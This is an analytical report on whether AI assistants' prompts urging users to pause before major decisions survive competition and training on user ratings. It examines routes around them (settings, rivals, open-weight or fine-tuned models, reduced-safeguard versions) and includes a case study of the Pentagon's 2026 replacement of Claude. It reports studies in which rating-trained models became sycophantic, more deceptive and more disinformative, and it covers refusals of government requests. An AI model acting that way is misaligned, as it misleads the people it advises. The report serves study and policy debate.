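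### How a behaviour can disappear before anyone leaves

The researchers recruited ordinary adults, not heads of firms or governments. Developers' data has a similar bias, because a widely used assistant handles far more everyday conversations than ones in which a leader makes a momentous decision. A developer who relies on average users' responses could therefore remove a pause prompt that many leaders would have accepted.

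A developer may compare versions of an assistant and release the one that gets better ratings or more return visits. Suppose a pause prompt appears in one conversation in a thousand and lowers satisfaction there by 0.64 points, the gap that Naveed and Fain estimated between their objective and ordinary assistants. Average satisfaction would fall by less than a thousandth of a point, which no practical test would detect, so a comparison of ratings would give the developer no reason to remove the prompt.

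Being rare protects pause prompts less if the developer trains the model on ratings of individual conversations. The conversations with pause prompts get the low ratings, so training makes the model less likely to produce such prompts in similar situations. This can happen even if no users switch to another assistant and nobody at the company decides that pause prompts are bad for business.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users looked favourable, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed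 slightly off. Public complaints then helped to reverse the release. Complaints might not have the same effect if an assistant stopped urging users to pause, because users notice gushing praise far more easily than the absence of a suggestion to wait.

Ratings of real conversations show a similar preference. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and two universities analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or take over their judgements and actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm, such as those in which Claude firmly judged the morality of a user's partner or wrote a user's entire personal message. A prompt to pause would return such decisions to the user, so training on ratings would probably discourage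 such prompts.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then trained them on which versions an audience of other language models preferred. ("Moloch" is a nickname for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value.) The trained models won more approval but also behaved worse.

| Setting | Gain | Accompanying harm |
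|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The harms appeared even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. This suggests that an instruction in a model specification to prompt users to pause might stop working if training rewards something else. But the percentages are relative, so a large increase can start from a low base, and a simulated audience may be easier to fool than a human one. The models were also trying to persuade strangers rather than advise the person they act for, who has to live with the results of bad advice.

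### Whether competition settles an assistant's character

If developers follow users' approval this closely, their own views about good advice may hardly matter. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, a version of MacAskill and Davidson's argument, treats this as the main objection to their work. Competition for profit, approval and military power might push every leading assistant into a narrow range of behaviour, probably very helpful and perhaps sycophantic. Or it might lead companies to let users choose their assistant's character. Users can also use instructions or fine-tuning to override whatever character remains. Either way, a developer's decision to include pause prompts would make little difference.

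MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures are strong but doubt that they determine everything. Companies with very different cultures succeed in the same market, and today's leading assistants already differ from one another. There may be only a handful of leading developers, or even one, when the most important decisions arise. If AI progress is very fast by then, competition may not have time to weaken a developer whose choices slightly lower its profits. Users also often come to an assistant without knowing exactly what they want. Someone unsure how to vote, for example, might be happy with several quite different ways of thinking it through.

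The experiments partly support this reply. Participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues wanted different things from an assistant, and Naveed and Fain found similar ratings for three assistants that differed greatly in how readily they gave in to users. Demand in the market also varies. In 2026, rival suppliers accepted Pentagon terms that Anthropic had refused, while some consumers moved to Claude. But the objective assistant's lower ratings suggest that developers have more freedom to make an assistant agreeable than candid. A single leading company would help only if it wanted pause prompts, since users would have no alternative if it dropped the prompts.

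Another reply is MacAskill and Davidson's point that changes such as encouragement to reflect can benefit society greatly with little downside for the developer. The engineering can be easy. Stanford reports that the team behind the sycophancy experiments made a model more critical just by telling it to begin its output with "wait a minute". The effect on user approval is less certain. Few people dropped out during three weeks of challenging conversations, which supports the reply, but the losses in the BIT trial show that the reply doesn't extend to steps people can't skip. Even rare pause prompts are hard to keep if the developer trains on individual ratings, unless it excludes the ratings of those prompts or rewards good ones separately.

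MacAskill and Davidson also argue that more than one outcome could be stable. People who grow up with assistants that have ethical commitments might be appalled by one that helps with anything, while people used to obedient tools might resent an assistant with views of its own. Companies would then build what their customers expected, and regulation could reinforce either pattern.

None of the experiments lasted long enough to test this, but they do show what users expect now. If the ordinary assistant already agrees with users most of the time, an objective one may seem disrespectful partly because it is unfamiliar. In the three-week study, people felt increasingly well understood by the sycophantic assistant, which suggests that habit can strengthen its appeal. But some of the Reddit users stopped trusting ChatGPT's praise once they recognised it as flattery. Expectations can evidently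 change, but a developer that tries to change them alone gets lower ratings while its rivals' assistants keep agreeing with users. If developers, governments and other powerful groups agreed on acceptable behaviour in advance, as MacAskill and Davidson suggest, developers would share that disadvantage.

### Why specifications are slow to change

Developers may also keep a behaviour only because it is troublesome to change. OpenAI says its Model Spec is meant to apply only up to three months ahead, but Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that rules written for current models could shape much more powerful ones.

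Part of the reason is technical. Developers train new models partly on text that older models produced, which can pass on attitudes even when the developer tries to filter them out. New models may also learn how an assistant behaves from what people write about it online. According to the essay, broad attitudes are likely to carry over most strongly, and specific, noticeable behaviours only weakly, because a developer can change those by adding suitable training data. A pause prompt is specific and noticeable, so a developer could probably add it in one generation of models and remove it in the next.

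A company's own procedures also delay changes. A specification may reflect agreement among lawyers, safety teams, executives and customers, and reopening it takes work. Staff have built training methods around it and may be proud of what they wrote. They also know roughly where the current rules fail, because the model has followed them in billions of conversations, whereas a major change could cause unfamiliar problems.

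Customers get used to a model's behaviour too. OpenAI found it hard to retire GPT-4o because many users were attached to its manner. Businesses also build software that relies on a model responding in a certain way. A program that sends a contract to a model and expects a summary could fail if the model asked whether the company should wait before signing. Developers might therefore have models suggest a pause only in conversations with people, so decisions that a firm has largely automated would go ahead without that suggestion.

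Public expectations can also protect a behaviour. Forethought gives the example of political impartiality. If everyone knows that assistants are impartial, a government or company that demands loyalty will visibly break a standard. Pause prompts don't have this protection yet, because few people would notice if they disappeared. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has introduced one, as with OpenAI's planned behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions.

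At present, most of this inertia favours assistants that don't urge a pause. The best opportunity to change that may come when developers introduce a new kind of product, such as a permanent AI adviser to a chief executive. Forethought calls these "wet cement" moments, because nobody has settled expectations about how the product should behave. A developer could include pause prompts from the start and let customers get used to them, although customers could still choose another developer's adviser.

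## The ways out and what each costs

A customer who wants to avoid pause prompts has five options, ranging from changing a setting to negotiating a special version of the model. Nobody seems to have measured how many people take any of them for that reason. The available evidence concerns ordinary purchasing, capability tests, refusals and usage restrictions, so it is a better guide to the drawbacks of each option than to how many people would choose it.

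### Changing the assistant's settings

If a developer lets users override its models' defaults, as OpenAI often does, an instruction such as "don't ask me whether to wait" would probably stop most pause prompts. Writing it takes a minute, and the user loses no capability because the model is the same. Anyone with an account can do this, and in a firm, the person who writes the assistant's standing instructions can do it for every employee at once.

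Turning prompts off reduces coverage more than dismissing them one at a time, because someone who dismisses a prompt has at least seen it and will see the next one. A user who turned prompts off in March, after a week of trivial interruptions, won't get one in November before selling their company. A developer could limit the damage by letting users switch off prompts for everyday matters only, or by making the setting expire. If the developer removed the setting altogether, people who strongly want to avoid prompts would have to find a more laborious way to do it.

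### Putting single questions to a rival

Partial switching costs little. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists June 2026 prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to hundreds of models. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. At those prices, a 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer cost four cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and less than one cent with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Attaching 100,000 tokens of board papers would have raised the cost to 54 cents and 13 cents, respectively. Models that reason at length before answering use more tokens, but the bill would still be trivial for a major decision.

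Having to explain the situation again is the larger drawback. The usual assistant may have access to the principal's files and months of earlier conversations, while the rival starts with neither. The principal also has to trust a second company with the details, which a firm's security rules may forbid.

Many firms already use more than one model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied business customers whose software sends requests directly to AI models. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share using several models in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of the firms using several models still gave more than 90 per cent of their use to one, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of experimentation. A substantial minority gave a second model at least 15 per cent.

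These figures probably overstate how many firms used a rival developer. Many of the firms with several models may have used only OpenAI's, because those were the only widely used models on Azure at the time.

Volume of use is also a poor measure of partial switching. Suppose a chief executive sends 1,000 requests a month to her usual assistant and ten to another. She looks like a loyal customer because the first gets 99 per cent of her requests. But if the other ten include every decision on which the first assistant would have urged a pause, it no longer has a chance to do so on any of her weighty decisions.

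### Moving to a rival altogether

How long a complete move takes depends mostly on what the principal has built around the assistant. A person with a chat subscription can open a new account in minutes, though they may miss the old assistant's record of past conversations. A firm's move takes much longer. Even switching between two models from the same developer can cause trouble. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a guide for programmers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if software requires it to use a particular tool, so firms switching from an older Claude model may have to rewrite some code.

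OpenRouter reduces this work by offering one standard connection to all its models, for a fee of 5.5 per cent on the credit that customers buy. Its customers switch models often. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model typically stayed in first place for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of use, and none of them had been on the market that February.

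However, much of this switching was between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell little. So customers can be slow to change developers even when they adopt new models quickly. If a developer introduced pause prompts together with a large improvement in capability, many customers might accept both.

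A firm that dislikes a new model's prompts to pause could also stay with the old version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained in substantial use after Claude 4 Sonnet came out. The firm might be able to wait a year or more, since Anthropic has said it won't retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027.

OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch easily, so a bank or ministry with its own software would switch more slowly than they do. Demirer and colleagues also warn that market shares on the platform don't represent the whole market.

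Switching from one leading developer to another need not mean losing much capability. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. In Anthropic's own results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on one test, by 53.9 per cent to 51.4. But switching helps only if the rival's assistant issues fewer pause prompts. If all the leading developers adopted them, a principal who wanted to avoid them would have to look at open-weight models.

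### Running an open-weight model

Users can run an open-weight model privately, and its developer can't change or withdraw their copies, as the British government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). A developer that released a model without pause prompts in 2026 couldn't add them to those copies in 2027. Anyone with the weights can also usually train out a behaviour that the developer trained in.

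The easiest way to use an open-weight model as published is to pay a company that hosts it. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies selling access to AI models in late 2025, most of which specialised in open-weight models. The researchers also found that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores. Someone already using OpenRouter can choose an open-weight model as quickly as any other rival.

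Despite their low prices, open-weight models accounted for only about a quarter of use on OpenRouter in December 2025. Chinese models include most of the best open-weight ones, and their share of firms' use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Lower prices and better models could explain that rise without any wish for a more compliant assistant, but it does show that many firms will use these models once they are good enough.

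Running a model privately takes more money and skill. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers with H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are powerful data-centre processors. Its staff checked their setup by reproducing some of the developer's published scores. A principal can therefore rent the hardware, but still needs engineers who can do this work. Some open-weight models are too big even for well-equipped offices to run. @IT describes running Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on local machines as unrealistic.

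Fine-tuning needs more specialised staff, and time to check that the changed model still gives good advice. Some firms already do it for other reasons. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that the finance company Ramp and the accounting firm EY were tuning Nvidia's open models to handle financial documents. A firm with such a team could remove pause prompts with little extra work, though a written instruction may be enough to stop such a mild behaviour.

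Getting permission to use an open-weight model can be harder than getting the hardware to run it. Alibaba's licence for the largest version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model restricts commercial use, according to @IT. In July 2026 the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. A principal who can't use them has to choose from a weaker group of open-weight models.

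An organisation with the right skills can switch to a more compliant model in the middle of a crisis. During a cyberattack, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so its staff used a GLM model instead. The case is only weak evidence that a pause prompt would make anyone switch, because the closed models refused to help rather than suggesting a pause.

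### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure the capability gap between open-weight and closed models by working out how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

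Other estimates vary with the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short cybersecurity tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the longer test as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations, and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities. CAISI tested a wider range of skills and judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

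Later figures don't show a steady narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the general lag might grow from 3–6 months to as much as 9. Chinese developers were losing access to advanced chips, and American companies were making it harder to train new models on their models' outputs.

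The most recent general estimate is lower than that forecast. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on a combined index of test scores. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A US agency that can't use Chinese models would face almost twice the lag.

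Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some companies host open-weight models badly, which could make the gap on private tests look too large.

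A lag in months also doesn't measure how far a model trails the best one available. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so someone who switched from it to GLM-5.2 would have lost nine points despite the short lag.

### What the lag means for advice

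An older model may be good enough to advise on a decision that doesn't involve competing with anyone. Someone deciding whether to retire early needs an adviser that understands pensions and asks about their health and family. If last spring's best model could do that, a better one may add little. RedMonk uses the closed models of November 2025 as a rough standard for "good enough" and thinks open-weight models had reached it by July 2026 at the latest.

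Many customers already use models that aren't the best available. Demirer and colleagues found that even at the 90th percentile of use on OpenRouter, customers were using models that scored well below the top. Customers doing legal work, which might seem to demand the strongest models, paid an average of only 16 cents per million input tokens.

Test results also suggest that how much is lost by switching depends on the task. On a set of difficult science questions, CAISI scored the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 91.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9. When the models had to rewrite whole programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. A principal may therefore lose little by using an open-weight model for a single answer about a contract, but could lose much more by using one as an AI chief of staff to plan and run a complex project.

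Using a weaker adviser matters more when an opponent has a better one. Suppose a decision needs an adviser that scores at least 45 on yaroslavvb's index. GLM-5.2, at 51, would be good enough if the decision affected only the principal. In a takeover battle against a company advised by Claude Fable 5, the principal would be nine points behind, even if both advisers were good by past standards. The cost model represents the loss from using a weaker model as *G*. As all models improve, *G* shrinks towards zero for isolated decisions, but in a contest it persists for as long as the opponent's adviser is better.

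The gap therefore discourages leaders from switching to an open-weight model in some of the situations where a pause prompt might matter most, such as a military confrontation. If AI progress sped up, the same time lag would mean a larger difference in capability, which would discourage them more. But a leader could still use the weaker model for one question and a leading model for everything else. The gap also doesn't stop leaders from using a rival's leading model or a special version of their current one.

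### Negotiating a special version

Large customers can sometimes persuade a developer to change the product for them. The clearest example is Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security users and which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. According to the court record of their later dispute, Claude Gov had different safeguards from the civilian version and could analyse top-secret documents. An addendum to Anthropic's usage policy also exempted these users from some of the restrictions on civilian customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* quotes a description of Claude Gov as a version that "refuses less" when handling sensitive material.

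Claude Gov changed how the model handled sensitive requests and which uses the contract allowed, not pause prompts, and nothing in the court record suggests that officials had complained about being urged to wait. But a developer willing to change safeguards and contract terms for an important customer would probably also be willing to remove an occasional suggestion to consult someone, since that gives up less control than lifting a usage restriction.

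Special versions can take a long time to arrange and cost a lot. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to obtain a top-secret facility clearance, and needed further approvals for government cloud systems. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. But that agreement covered much more than changes in Claude's behaviour, and Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for a symbolic $1. An agency that only wanted fewer pause prompts in a product it already used would need much less time and money.

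Some developers offer special versions of their models by application. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The two cost the same, but most customers must pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes before they can use Mythos 5.2. If a developer offered a version without pause prompts on similar terms, even a company with too little bargaining power to negotiate for one could get it.

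A special version gives the principal much of what leaving would because it removes the friction. The principal keeps the same model, so *G* is zero. Staff already know how to use it, and most of the software and approvals can stay in place, so *S* is small. If the burden of negotiating is *V*, a principal who wants to be rid of the prompts should prefer negotiating to leaving when *V* is less than *S* + *G*. That is likely for a government with thousands of users. An individual subscriber has almost no chance of getting a developer to negotiate, so leaving is easier.

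A developer that agrees to remove pause prompts for a customer keeps that customer, but stake-weighted coverage falls as far as it would if the customer had moved to a rival without the prompts. Neither customer numbers nor a measure of pause prompts that counts only the standard version would show this loss. Counting departures would also miss developers' own leaders, who may not need to negotiate with anyone.

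A developer that agrees to reduce its assistant's prompts to pause keeps some control that it would lose if the customer left. It could remove the prompts for routine work but keep them for irreversible decisions, or remove them only if the customer has its own review process. A customer may still find the remaining limits unacceptable, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude in 2026. The developer of an open-weight model has little control after releasing it.

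### The five routes compared

The times in the table are rough estimates, apart from the 18 months of vetting for secret work.

| Route | What it takes | Time | Capability lost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the settings | An instruction, if the developer allows it | Minutes | None | Anyone with an account; in a firm, often an administrator |
| Ask a rival one question | A second account, a few cents and a fresh explanation | Minutes | Little, apart from the first assistant's knowledge of the case | Most individuals; staff whose security rules permit it |
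| Move to a rival | A new subscription for a person; new software connections, testing, training and approvals for a firm | Minutes to hours for a person; weeks to months for a firm | Often little, sometimes a gain | Anyone, but large organisations move slowly |
| Use a hosted open-weight model | An account with a hosting company | Minutes | About three to six months of progress, possibly more on long tasks | Anyone whose employer, licence and government permit it |
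| Run or fine-tune an open-weight model privately | Data-centre chips, bought or rented, and specialist staff | Days to months | About the same, unless fine-tuning makes the model better or worse | Governments, larger firms and skilled individuals |
| Negotiate a special version | Bargaining power, or a pass in a verification programme; security approvals for secret work | Weeks to months; 18 months of vetting for Anthropic's top-secret clearance | None or very little | Governments, large customers and verified organisations |

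## How the Pentagon replaced Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, stopped using Claude for most or all of its work because Anthropic would not drop two limits on military use. The dispute was about usage restrictions and, to a lesser extent, refusals. It was not about Claude urging users to pause, so it shows how a powerful customer leaves an assistant and how long that takes, but not whether being urged to wait would make a customer leave.

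### The demand for all lawful uses

The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which already used Claude Gov, wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

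On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's. Meanwhile Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was trading draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In Hirschman's terms, the Pentagon tried voice (pressing for changes) before exit (leaving), and it got most of what it wanted through voice.

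Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. If Anthropic didn't accept all lawful uses by 5 pm on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and anyone affiliated with the department. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, an option no ordinary customer has, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

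Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

### Why neither side gave way

The Pentagon mainly argued that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that a company shouldn't be able to overrule them through its terms of service. In an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Michael said that federal law and the Pentagon's own policies already ruled out both uses Anthropic wanted to forbid. Beyond that, he argued, people have to trust the military "to do the right thing".

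The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, makes a related argument about reliability of supply in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*. The institute argues that a supplier creates an operational risk if it can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology, even if it doesn't intend sabotage. A commander who learns mid-operation that a tool won't do something has no time to renegotiate the contract.

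Anthropic also argued from reliability, but it meant the model's reliability. It said Claude was not yet dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. The company also gave the court a reason that wasn't technical, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

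Unless existing law is adequate, a clause allowing all lawful uses permits much of what Anthropic feared. For example, Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Michael's last offer on 27 February would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, web browsing and financial information bought from data brokers. If the source was right, the two sides disagreed about real uses as well as about principle.

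Yet the two restrictions seem to have obstructed very little work. Outside the negotiations, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance, according to evidence the government didn't dispute. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. In the cost model, the friction per task was close to zero, so lost time can't explain why the Pentagon left. The Pentagon objected to someone else making the final decision about future uses. A pause prompt leaves that decision with the principal, so it should draw less of this objection.

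According to the court record, Michael stated that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Having to make that call during an operation would force a stop, and a private company would decide whether to lift it. Michael treated the remark as a demand for an "approval role", but the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

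Michael also held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation, in a comment to a software contractor. The record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use. This is weak evidence that officials may resent even a question, since it came from a company executive, through a third party, during a bitter negotiation. Officers might react very differently to an assistant that privately asks whether a decision can wait until morning.

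### The order of 27 February and the two designations

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies from hostile countries. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even outside their defence work, but said Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

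The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes with different definitions. The older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, section 4713 of title 41, is part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, by 1 September, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

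Negotiations continued after the designations. The next morning, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The California court later found this hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk. The email suggests that Michael still hoped to keep Anthropic as a supplier if he could get the terms he wanted.

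The ban also led other organisations to drop Claude. According to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, a partner at J2 Ventures, which invests in defence start-ups, said that ten of its companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. These firms were protecting their contracts, so their switch is not evidence that they disliked anything Claude did.

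### What the other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon had potential replacements for Claude as soon as the ban began. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI already had contracts with the department and had agreed to any lawful use of their tools. In the week of the ban, xAI became the second company, after Anthropic, to win approval for classified work. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis by Harris and Cho for Congress, reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

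OpenAI also set limits on the Pentagon's use of its technology. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of the ban that he shared Anthropic's red lines. In principles for its national security work published in July, OpenAI states that its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions", as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The list contains one more prohibition than Anthropic had insisted on.

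It is unclear how OpenAI's contract can permit every lawful use and also contain three bans. The bans may only follow existing law and policy, which Michael said already covered surveillance and autonomous weapons. If so, OpenAI would forbid nothing the Pentagon considered lawful. Amodei reportedly dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was a competitor who had lost the customer hours earlier, and the published descriptions don't show who was right.

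Either way, the Pentagon moved to suppliers whose limits it could accept, not necessarily to suppliers without limits. Premise 2 of the objection requires only that an alternative lack the particular friction the principal dislikes. At least three large companies offered such an alternative before the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude.

### The courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the president's order on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges under section 4713, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the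 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After the two rulings, the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude, and other agencies could use it again.

On 27 August Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. According to the ruling, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter a model or switch it off once it was running on the department's systems. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new model before approving it.

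Lin's decision did not stop the Pentagon from switching. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and objected only to the penalties it had added. Even a complete victory for Anthropic on these grounds would not have affected premise 3.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a security risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude, which had stopped it from performing tasks government users requested. Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic could enforce its contract limits through training, the Pentagon could fear that a critical defence system might "fail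 to engage".

The California record includes one such set of refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result. The military's version had an agreed usage policy, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it once the model was in place. The majority's worry is stronger for future versions, since Anthropic could train new limits into them. The Pentagon's tests might catch such limits, but they can't cover every situation that arises in a war.

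The majority read "manipulate" to cover what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's motive. It isn't clear how far that reading extends to milder behaviour. A pause prompt doesn't prevent a task if an officer can dismiss it, but in an automated system with nobody to dismiss it, the same prompt could stop the system from acting, which is the danger Katsas described.

Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national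 security threat.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its September ruling. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic repeats in its petition Henderson's concern that the law could now reach every government contractor, and argues that Hegseth bypassed the notice and response the statute requires. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. No decision had emerged by late November, so the September ruling stood.

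### How long it took to leave

The civilian agencies cut off access to Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. But replacing a tool takes more work than blocking it, and on 2 March the health department, which had announced that it would disable Claude, was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". These agencies stopped using Claude the fastest but may have gone without some help they had relied on.

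The Pentagon's exit took much longer.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | State of the Pentagon's exit |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Hegseth allows six months for the change |
| 1 May | 63 | Eight other companies have agreements for classified systems |
| 8 June | 101 | Staff are still testing rival models as replacements |
| 27 August | 181 | Hegseth's six months end |
| 10 September | 195 | 90 per cent of the classified AI workload has reportedly left Anthropic |
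| Late September | About 210 | Military users reportedly still rely on Claude |
| 5 October | 220 | The Pentagon tells the BBC that it has ceased using Anthropic's products |
| 20 November | 266 | Michael describes the end of use in narrower terms |

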